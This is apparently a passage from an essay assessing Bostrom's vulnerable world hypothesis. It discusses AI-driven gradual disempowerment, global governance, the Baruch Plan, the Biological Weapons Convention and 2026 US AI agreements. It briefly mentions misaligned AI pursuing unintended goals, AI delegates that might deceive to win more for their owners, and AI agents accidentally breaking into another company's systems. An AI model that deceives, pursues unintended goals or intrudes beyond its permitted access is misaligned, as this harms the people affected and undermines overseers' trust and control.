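The assumption that owners spend nothing on the firms' goods matters less. If owners spent a fifth of their profits on these goods, the share of jobs automated in the example would fall only from 65 to 64 per cent.

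### How far automation has gone

The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to a US Census Bureau survey that asked the same question both times. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) report the figures. A firm can use AI without replacing anybody, so the rise is weak evidence of AI's effect on jobs.

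AI developers have gone much further. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

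Some employers say that AI is replacing their staff. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 employees in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the roles unnecessary. Such statements are weak evidence by themselves, because a company that hired too many people may prefer to attribute its layoffs to AI.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, studied young workers in occupations that AI is most able to take over. Their August 2026 update found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers. But the update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement", so the damage seems concentrated among people at the start of their careers.

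Other studies found smaller effects. Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, found no discernible disruption across the American labour market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The mix of jobs held by recent graduates had diverged only slightly from that of older graduates, and a slowing economy could explain the change as well as AI could. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official records and ruled out average effects of more than 1 per cent on earnings or hours. Both studies predate the much more capable AI agents of 2026, so they are better evidence about chatbots than about the systems companies are installing now.

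These figures measure adoption or its effects on jobs, and none is evidence that people have lost control. An engineer can still reject code Claude has written, and a board can still cancel the contract. Stronger evidence would be a company or government that wanted to take work back from AI and could not, perhaps because nobody there still knew how to do it or because rivals would overtake it in the meantime.

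The layoff model has not had a real test either. Its distinctive prediction is that profits will fall while firms lay off workers in large numbers, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that this would happen only after AI had displaced far more workers than it has so far.

### Who would still have power

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* agrees that states may lose their incentive to put citizens first once citizens' labour has little value, and that power could then pass to a few capital owners, executives and officials. But it finds little reason to think that these people would lose power too, unless AI were misaligned, meaning it pursued goals its developers or users did not intend.

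One could reply that people can be in charge in name only. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he doesn't decide how to spend them. A minister who relies on AI to draft laws, explain them and predict their effects might likewise end up approving whatever it proposes. The AI could be working as its designers intended, serving the ministry's interests, which can differ from the minister's and the public's.

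The comparison with English kings has a weakness, though, because the kings noticed they were losing power. Their opponents executed one in 1649 and drove another from the throne in 1688. Today's leaders would probably resist too, and they would have capable AI to warn them. This makes it considerably more plausible that ordinary citizens would lose power than that everyone would.

Citizens might not need wages if they owned part of the AI economy or if the government taxed it and shared out the proceeds. In the economy that grew from 100 to 300, 270 did not go to wages. A 10 per cent tax on that amount would raise 27, almost enough to replace the 30 that workers had lost, so a lack of money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to supporting them.

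But people who live on such payments depend on the state to keep making them. Today, people who lose their savings can usually keep working, and dissatisfied workers can strike. Shares would give people a stronger claim than benefits do, but the richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of household-owned shares. Shareholders also need the state to protect their property. Voters have good reason to settle the terms while the economy still needs their work.

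Competition may also serve people better than the layoff model suggests. In the example with seven firms, when the automated share rises from 35 to 65 per cent, buyers get the same quantity of goods and the price falls by $10.50. The model counts this as lost revenue for firms, but buyers gain from it. Workers could save at most $10.50 per original job, half of the $21 they lose in income, while customers whose income comes from elsewhere would be better off. Competition benefits people who have money to spend, so it protects ordinary people only as long as they have an income.

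Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI delegates could represent people, arguing for their interests and keeping up with faster institutions. A citizen with a good AI adviser would be harder to mislead and could challenge an official decision without paying a lawyer. But rich people could afford more capable delegates, and a delegate that deceives or takes risks might win more for its owner than a careful one. Delegates would therefore work better with rules about what they may do and a guarantee that everyone has access to a good one.

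*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Mass unemployment could instead lead to strikes, riots or the election of a government that promised to stop it. Such a backlash might halt the process early, but it would be most likely to succeed while employers and governments still needed the protesters.

### Whether this would count as devastation

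People could lose most of their influence without civilisational devastation as Bostrom defines it. He sets thresholds for lost output and deaths, but in the earlier example GDP triples while wages halve, and a population with no power could still be alive and comfortable.

Kulveit and colleagues think the process could go further, until people were unable to secure even their basic needs. That could kill enough people to meet the definition, but it is the most speculative part of the argument, because those in control of an enormously productive economy would have to deny everyone else even the small share needed to keep them alive.

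Bostrom also mentions an alternative version of his hypothesis about existential catastrophe, meaning the extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent ruin of its potential to achieve anything of value. He presents this as a higher bar than devastation. Yet a permanent loss of human influence might count as an existential catastrophe without counting as devastation, if it left humanity unable to shape its own future while output kept growing and nobody died.

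### Rulers who no longer need their populations

In a note, Bostrom considers a much more violent danger, in which political leaders are willing to kill a very large part of their own populations to keep power or gain resources. Today this would usually backfire, because it would provoke revolts and wreck the economy. But a centralised AI police force might be able to suppress any revolt, and robots might replace the workers.

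He treats this as a special case of Type-2a in which several regimes together reach the threshold for devastation by harming their own people. Gradual automation could therefore begin as a problem of many weak actors and end by giving a few powerful ones a dangerous new option. No ruler would have to carry out all of the automation deliberately, since private companies would already have replaced most workers to save money.

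Bostrom thinks the same technology would often weaken the motive to kill. A ruler whose police could stop any revolt would not need to kill large numbers of people to stay in power. Automation would also make the country much richer, so a smaller share of its income would give everyone a high standard of living. If the population's present standard of living takes 60 per cent of national income, maintaining it would take 6 per cent after a tenfold rise in output.

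This is reassuring about rulers who want only security and wealth, but less so about rulers who want to kill out of hatred or ideology and had held back because they needed workers and soldiers. Even a ruler with ordinary motives might begrudge the 6 per cent, particularly in an arms race, where a rival that spent less on its people could spend more on weapons.

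## Whether stronger global governance is the remedy

Governments made a nuclear first strike less tempting by hiding missiles at sea, and they protected the ozone layer with a treaty that put non-members at a disadvantage. Bostrom doubts that such remedies will work for every dangerous technology. He argues that a general ability to stabilise the world would require global governance strong enough to make states cooperate even when vital security interests are at stake.

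### The argument by elimination

Bostrom considers four ways to prevent devastation: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing individuals much more effectively, and governing states much more effectively.

Stopping all technological development would mean ending inventive work almost everywhere. Bostrom thinks this is unrealistic, and that the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. But he favours giving up particular lines of research, such as enriching uranium with lasers, which could make bomb material easier to produce. More broadly, he recommends "differential technological development", or slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them.

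This policy is hard to apply when a state wants the dangerous technology. A government that fears a rival may fund research on tracking submarines because the results would threaten that rival. Type-2b technologies attract money because millions of people want to buy them.

Changing motives could help with Type-2a, since friendlier attitudes in two governments might be enough, but nobody has a dependable way to produce them. For Type-2b, it would mean persuading a large part of humanity, in competition with advertisers, religions and political movements. Bostrom adds in a note that a small increase in benevolence might still help indirectly by building support for stronger institutions.

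Appeals for caution do little for either type, because they leave the incentives as they were.

Better policing is Bostrom's main answer to Type-1, but it does not restrain governments, which control the police. A state that could watch every citizen could enforce any limit on emissions, but it would first have to decide to adopt one. Bostrom also suspects that stronger control at home could make wars between states worse. The bloodiest wars depended on governments that were good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda. Surveillance might make arms treaties easier to verify, but he finds it just as plausible that its overall effect on Type-2a would be harmful unless states had a reliable way to settle disputes.

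The argument for stronger global governance works by ruling out the alternatives, so it is only as good as its list of them. Each alternative is assessed as a general solution, but one that fails in general may still work in a particular case, as cheap solar power partly has for climate change.

### The "runaway mob"

Some Type-2b cases would need strong policing as well. Bostrom imagines a mob that kills anyone who refuses to join. Each person who joins out of fear makes the mob slightly larger and more frightening to the next, so people with ordinary motives can produce a disaster that almost none of them wanted.

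The authorities can fine polluters afterwards, but they have much less time to respond to a growing mob. If it began with 100 people and doubled every day, it would have about 100,000 members after 10 days and 100 million after 20. Police who could easily have dispersed it in the first few days would soon be outnumbered.

Bostrom's more realistic version is an invention that makes organised crime much easier to expand, perhaps a cryptocurrency-based system of payments and rewards. Many states already struggle to control organised crime. If one of them could not or would not suppress the new kind, its neighbours would be in danger too. This case might therefore require both policing within states and an authority that could compel states to provide it.

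### What the authority would have to do

Bostrom calls the solution to a Type-2a problem "trivial" once effective global governance exists. The global authority would "simply prohibit" states from using the technology destructively. In the "safe first strike" case, it could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and send inspectors with as much access as they needed. It could also keep some nuclear weapons in case a state secretly rebuilt its own.

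A global authority's own nuclear weapons would matter because disarmament makes small amounts of cheating more valuable. The world has roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads. If inspectors accounted for 99.9 per cent of them, 12 could remain hidden. Twelve extra warheads mean little to a country whose rival has thousands, but they would give that country a monopoly if everyone else had none. An authority with 200 warheads would remove most of that advantage, though every state would then have to trust whoever controlled them.

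The global authority in Bostrom's argument would only have to prevent wars between great powers, stop races for weapons of mass destruction, regulate the most dangerous technologies and manage the worst commons problems. It could leave trade, taxes and most other matters to states. The hypothesis does not require the authority to be fully legitimate. A single superpower would do if it were dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency.

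He also warns against waiting until a threat is obvious. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, and the world spent more than 10 trillion dollars on nuclear weapons, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. Countries need time to understand a proposal, negotiate its details and set up the institutions, and one government may change its mind while another is still being persuaded. The Montreal Protocol came thirteen years after the first scientific warning about CFCs, whereas the Soviet Union had its own bomb only four years after Hiroshima.

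### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States proposed something close to Bostrom's solution. The *Acheson–Lilienthal Report*, which Robert Oppenheimer helped to write, recommended that an international body own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic production, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version of this plan to a United Nations commission on 14 June. The body would also license and inspect safer work, such as research. States that broke the rules would face swift punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after an adequate system of control was working.

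Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first sign a ban on atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and talks about control would follow. The Soviet Union objected to giving up its veto in a United Nations where the United States had far more support. It also objected to foreign control over a large part of its industry, and to inspectors who would see much else that it kept secret. Meanwhile, the Americans would have kept their bombs and their knowledge of how to make them. At the end of December, ten of the commission's twelve members approved the American approach, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Without Soviet consent, the plan went no further.

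An example shows why the order mattered so much. Suppose each government values working international control at 100, a world in which both sides have the bomb at 40, and a world in which only its rival has the bomb at 0. A government that has to give up its bombs or its bomb project first should do so only if it is more than 40 per cent sure that the other will keep the agreement. The Soviet Union had to take this risk under Baruch's plan and the United States had to take it under Gromyko's, so changing the order shifted the risk without removing it.

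Treaties often reduce such risks by dividing the bargain into small steps, but this is hard when one side has a monopoly. The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, and keeping even two or three would have left it the only nuclear power.

Inspectors would have had to show that no country was hiding a mine, a reactor or an enrichment plant, and that nobody was taking material from the known ones. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. If a plant handled 1,000 kilograms a year and the inspectors' measurements were wrong by 1 per cent, they could miss 10 kilograms. The *Acheson–Lilienthal Report* addressed part of this problem by proposing that only the international body run such plants. Any plant run by a national government would then be a violation in itself, and inspectors would not have to work out what it was for.

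Better terms might not have saved the plan. Stalin had already ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and the United States tested one at Bikini Atoll less than three weeks after Baruch's speech. Bostrom notes that most of the scientists on the American project favoured international control but no longer had much influence.

The two governments could not agree to create the authority, so the plan failed before any prohibition took effect. This is the weakest point in Bostrom's remedy, because the distrust that makes a strong authority necessary also makes states unwilling to set one up. Anyone proposing global governance has to explain how states would overcome that distrust.

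His alternative, a dominant superpower, did not solve the problem in 1946 either. The United States then had the world's largest economy and its only atomic bombs. The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought it should press the Soviet Union to accept international control, threatening war if necessary. But American leaders were unwilling to start another world war for this purpose, and nine bombs might not have been enough to win it. A country would therefore need to be far more dominant than the United States was then, and trying to become so would give its rivals a strong reason to attack or sabotage it first.

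### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and in force since 1975, is a real case of states agreeing to "simply prohibit" a weapon. Members may not develop, make or store biological weapons. But the treaty has no inspectors, and a country that suspects another of cheating can only consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

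The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then broke it. In 1973 it founded Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories that worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. The whole Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a leak but could not prove it, and they learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), Matthew Meselson and colleagues mapped where the victims had been and found that most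 lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the site.

Fear explains some of this. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later wrote that he had believed the United States had its own secret programme until he toured American sites in 1991. If Soviet leaders believed the same, they were partly in an assurance game, and inspections could have reassured them as well as exposed them. The United States had publicly renounced biological weapons in 1969, but that alone was not enough to reassure them.

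Verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention would have been harder than counting missiles, because a fermentation tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax. The treaty bans agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, so inspectors would have had to judge a factory's purpose. They could have asked whether it made more than its customers could use, why it needed such strict containment, or why it tested how well germs spread through the air.

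Even weak inspections might have exposed a programme of that size. Suppose a state hides weapons work in 20 plants, inspectors visit a random 5 per cent of all its plants each year, and each visit to one of the 20 has a 30 per cent chance of uncovering the work. The chance of detection is about 26 per cent in one year and 95 per cent over ten. If the state uses only one plant, the chance over ten years is 14 per cent. These figures assume that the state cannot clean up before a visit, though the Soviet Union would certainly have tried.

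Countries spent more than six years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials said it would not catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk. The first objection is most convincing for small programmes, which matter more as biotechnology improves. If one laboratory could make a devastating germ, the problem would increasingly become a Type-1 vulnerability.

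The convention supports Bostrom's view that a promise without enforcement is a poor defence against a state with a strong motive to cheat. It also shows that enforcing a ban would be harder than he suggests, because a world authority would have the same difficulty judging what a fermentation tank was for.

### The agreements of September 2026

The United States and China have taken a much smaller step on AI. On 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The next exchange was due by November. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026).

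An incident channel could be valuable in a crisis. If a swarm of American AI agents broke into Chinese computers by accident, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing would need to know quickly that Washington had not ordered it. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline for similar reasons in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. But a hotline only helps states that want to avoid conflict. A channel and a dialogue do not limit what either country may build, so inspectors would have nothing to check.

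On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that it is voluntary and that no court can enforce it. Trump had promised to name someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026).

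Outside auditors could reassure a developer that its rivals are being careful, if they see enough and can publish what they find. But if a developer gains by cutting safety whatever its rivals do, an accord without penalties does not remove that gain. This weakness is easier to correct than the one in the Baruch Plan, because the signatories are American companies and Congress could turn their promises into law. Anthropic signed the accord, and two months later its chief executive was still asking Congress for binding rules. The United States and China lack an authority that both would obey, as the rival powers did in 1946.

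### Objections to surveillance

Many critics of the hypothesis focus on Bostrom's most alarming example, a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device that continuously records sound and video for computers to analyse. He uses it to show what stopping every member of the apocalyptic residual might require, so objections to it apply mainly to Type-1 scenarios.

The astronomer Ćirković suggests in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that surveillance could create the people it is meant to stop. Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, comes to despise humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, and she invites aliens to invade. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant part of the "apocalyptic residual", the people who want to destroy civilisation. Stronger surveillance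 could then produce more such people, which would seem to justify still more surveillance. The mechanism is plausible, but a novel is weak evidence of how often it occurs.

He expects this spiral to worsen Type-2a vulnerabilities as well as Type-1. He suggests in a note that totalitarian states might handle Type-2b best, since intrusive surveillance would probably reveal any slow process involving many people. That is doubtful where the state profits from the harm. The Soviet Union, for example, watched its citizens closely and still polluted on a vast scale.

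Nielsen is also wary of living in a surveillance state, but he asks whether engineers could design "provably beneficial surveillance", with strong guarantees that it would detect catastrophic threats while protecting liberty. He points out that governments have usually built surveillance systems with little outside oversight, so some of the worst abuses may be easy to reduce. Such a system would be useful mainly against individuals. Outsiders could restrain a government only if it gave them access to its weapons sites.

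The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous, because he has yet to see data showing this. He quotes the futurist Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage small actors can do. This is a fair challenge to Type-1 scenarios, but it does not apply to a nuclear standoff between two states or a gas that a billion people release.

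### Objections that also apply to incentives

More broadly, Hanson objects that Bostrom says little about the drawbacks of stronger governance on the grounds that people already know them well. He argues that anyone who looks for new benefits of governance in extreme future scenarios should look just as hard for new costs. He applies the legal saying "bad cases make bad law" to policy based on such scenarios, and he worries that existing institutions handle extreme possibilities especially badly.

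Bostrom acknowledges that a world government would be a "single point of failure" and that, if captured by a harmful ideology, it might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He says his argument gives one reason for stronger governance but does not settle whether it would be good overall. Suppose the world has a 10 per cent chance of devastation this century and a global authority would reduce it to 2 per cent. If lasting tyranny would be as bad as devastation, the authority is worth having only if it brings less than an 8 per cent chance of tyranny. Nobody has a good estimate of any of these probabilities.

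A global authority could cause a catastrophe. Some of the deadliest events in history were massacres and famines that governments inflicted on their own people, and civil wars have killed on the same scale as wars between states. To stay in power, a world government might crush dissent, hold back inventions that helped its opponents, and develop the weapons and surveillance it was supposed to control. It would also be open to lobbying, so it might choose not to solve problems that it had the power to solve. Many governments, for example, subsidise fossil fuels although no foreign rival forces them to.

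These dangers depend on how much power the authority has. An agency that inspected a few hundred nuclear sites would have little opportunity to oppress anyone. An agency with its own nuclear weapons and the right to overrule governments would have far more opportunity, and preventing Bostrom's hardest Type-2a cases may require one.

Others hope that protective technology will help. If every dangerous invention has an antidote, faster progress could shorten the time between the two. Suppose a dangerous technology arrives in year 10 and its antidote in year 20, with a 2 per cent chance of disaster in each year between. The total risk is about 18 per cent. If everything arrives twice as fast, the gap shrinks to five years and the risk to about 10 per cent.

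This reasoning applies well to some incentive cases. Missile submarines made a first strike less attractive, and solar panels reduced the gain from burning coal. But faster technological progress does little to speed up treaty negotiations. If the only remedy is an agreement that takes 13 years, faster progress makes the danger arrive sooner without bringing the remedy any closer. A defensive invention can also increase a rival's fear, as missile defence does, and Bostrom notes that for some technologies destruction may always be easier than protection.

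Ćirković would rather identify black-ball technologies before anyone invents them. He proposes a map of possible technologies, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, that would show what each discovery leads to and where the dangers are. He thinks its makers would not need to understand every technology in detail, just as a good mechanic can repair a car by knowing how its main groups of parts work together. Forecasters already map single industries with methods such as expert surveys and patent analysis, and he thinks anyone who calls a larger map impossible should have to prove it.

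Such a map would give countries more time to negotiate. But in a Type-2a case, it might also show rival governments which weapons were worth racing for. Ćirković presents his proposals as additions to Bostrom's, and someone would still have to persuade states to avoid the dangerous branches.

Nielsen argues that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns all possible future technologies, and how destructive each one is depends on what else exists at the time. Fire, for example, is less dangerous in a city with fire engines and building codes. Because safety is often a public good that companies have too little reason to supply, he also wants markets to reward protective technology, a proposal directly relevant to Type-2b.

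### Whose security?

Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, argues that treating threats to humanity as matters of national security could make them worse, and that policy should protect humankind as a whole. This criticism applies directly to Type-2a, where each government endangers everyone by trying to protect its own country. American and Soviet leaders both treated the Baruch Plan as a matter of national security, and each could give sound national reasons for refusing to go first.

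A president who sincerely wanted to protect humankind would be less willing to put foreigners at risk, but would still have to consider whether a rival would exploit that restraint.

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask whether such a policy would safeguard humanity or globalise power. This is a particular concern with Bostrom's dominant superpower, which could claim to be saving humankind while serving itself. Ćirković thinks they misunderstand Bostrom. As he reads the proposal, it accepts more potential for totalitarianism only in proportion to the size of the threat. This defence relies on somebody measuring the threat honestly, and a government that wants more power has a reason to exaggerate it.

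*The Fragile World Hypothesis* (Manheim, 2020) considers the danger that, as societies become more complex and interconnected, a failure in one system could spread to others, so that civilisation might collapse without any single disastrous invention. This can resemble Type-2b. A company saves money by not keeping spare stock, but if every company does this, a small interruption can leave them all without supplies. Global rules could require larger reserves. However, if they also made every country use the same systems, one fault could affect every country.

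### Many overlapping institutions

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying communities that had neither anarchy nor a powerful authority at the top, the two options Bostrom's argument can suggest. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she describes the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule dating from 1517 forbids anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than they can feed through the winter. A local official fines people who break the rule and keeps half of each fine. The herdsmen avoided the tragedy of the commons for centuries because they could easily count one another's cows and expected to remain neighbours.

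Ostrom applied the same thinking to global warming in *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009). She argues for a "polycentric" approach, meaning one with many centres of decision, in which cities, regions, companies and groups of countries act without waiting for a worldwide treaty. Many of their efforts bring local benefits, such as cleaner air or lower fuel bills. These groups can also try different policies, learn which work, and build the trust that a wider agreement needs. This is one answer to Bostrom's worry about timing, because small institutions can start before everyone agrees on a large one.

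Her approach suits Type-2b problems in which actors can see what others do and deal with each other repeatedly. It is less promising for a first strike, because the loser may have no later chance to punish the attacker. But overlapping institutions have helped even with nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, international inspectors, export controls and American promises to defend allies made building a bomb harder or less attractive for other countries. None of these amounts to a world government, although they relied heavily on pressure from the superpowers, which kept their own weapons.

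### Do successful treaties refute Bostrom?

The Montreal Protocol succeeded without an authority above its members, as Bostrom mentions. That is consistent with his claim that states cannot reliably solve global problems without strong global governance. A counterexample would need to involve a threat of devastation and powerful states that expected to gain a great deal by breaking the agreement. Protecting the ozone layer was an easier problem, since the United States had reason to do it even alone. The Cold War comes closest to a counterexample, but missiles secure from attack and perhaps luck did much to prevent devastation.

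His claim is also imprecise. The hypothesis predicts devastation unless civilisation "sufficiently" leaves the semi-anarchic default condition, but he does not say exactly how much is sufficient. If a treaty with trade penalties counts as leaving it, the remedy may be much milder than his discussion of world government suggests. If only an authority that can overrule any state counts, a treaty that prevented devastation without one would be evidence against the hypothesis. Supporters should choose between these meanings before they see whether a treaty succeeds.

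Bostrom's better argument is that treaties which usually work would probably still fail at least once if many dangerous technologies emerged over a long period. Suppose there are ten such technologies, and treaties have an independent 90 per cent chance of containing each. The chance that they contain all ten is only 35 per cent. Success with the easier cases would then give little assurance that treaties would contain them all.

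The same arithmetic applies to his remedy, because a global authority would have to remain both strong and well run. If it had a 0.5 per cent chance each year of collapsing or falling into the wrong hands, it would have about a 63 per cent chance of doing so within 200 years.
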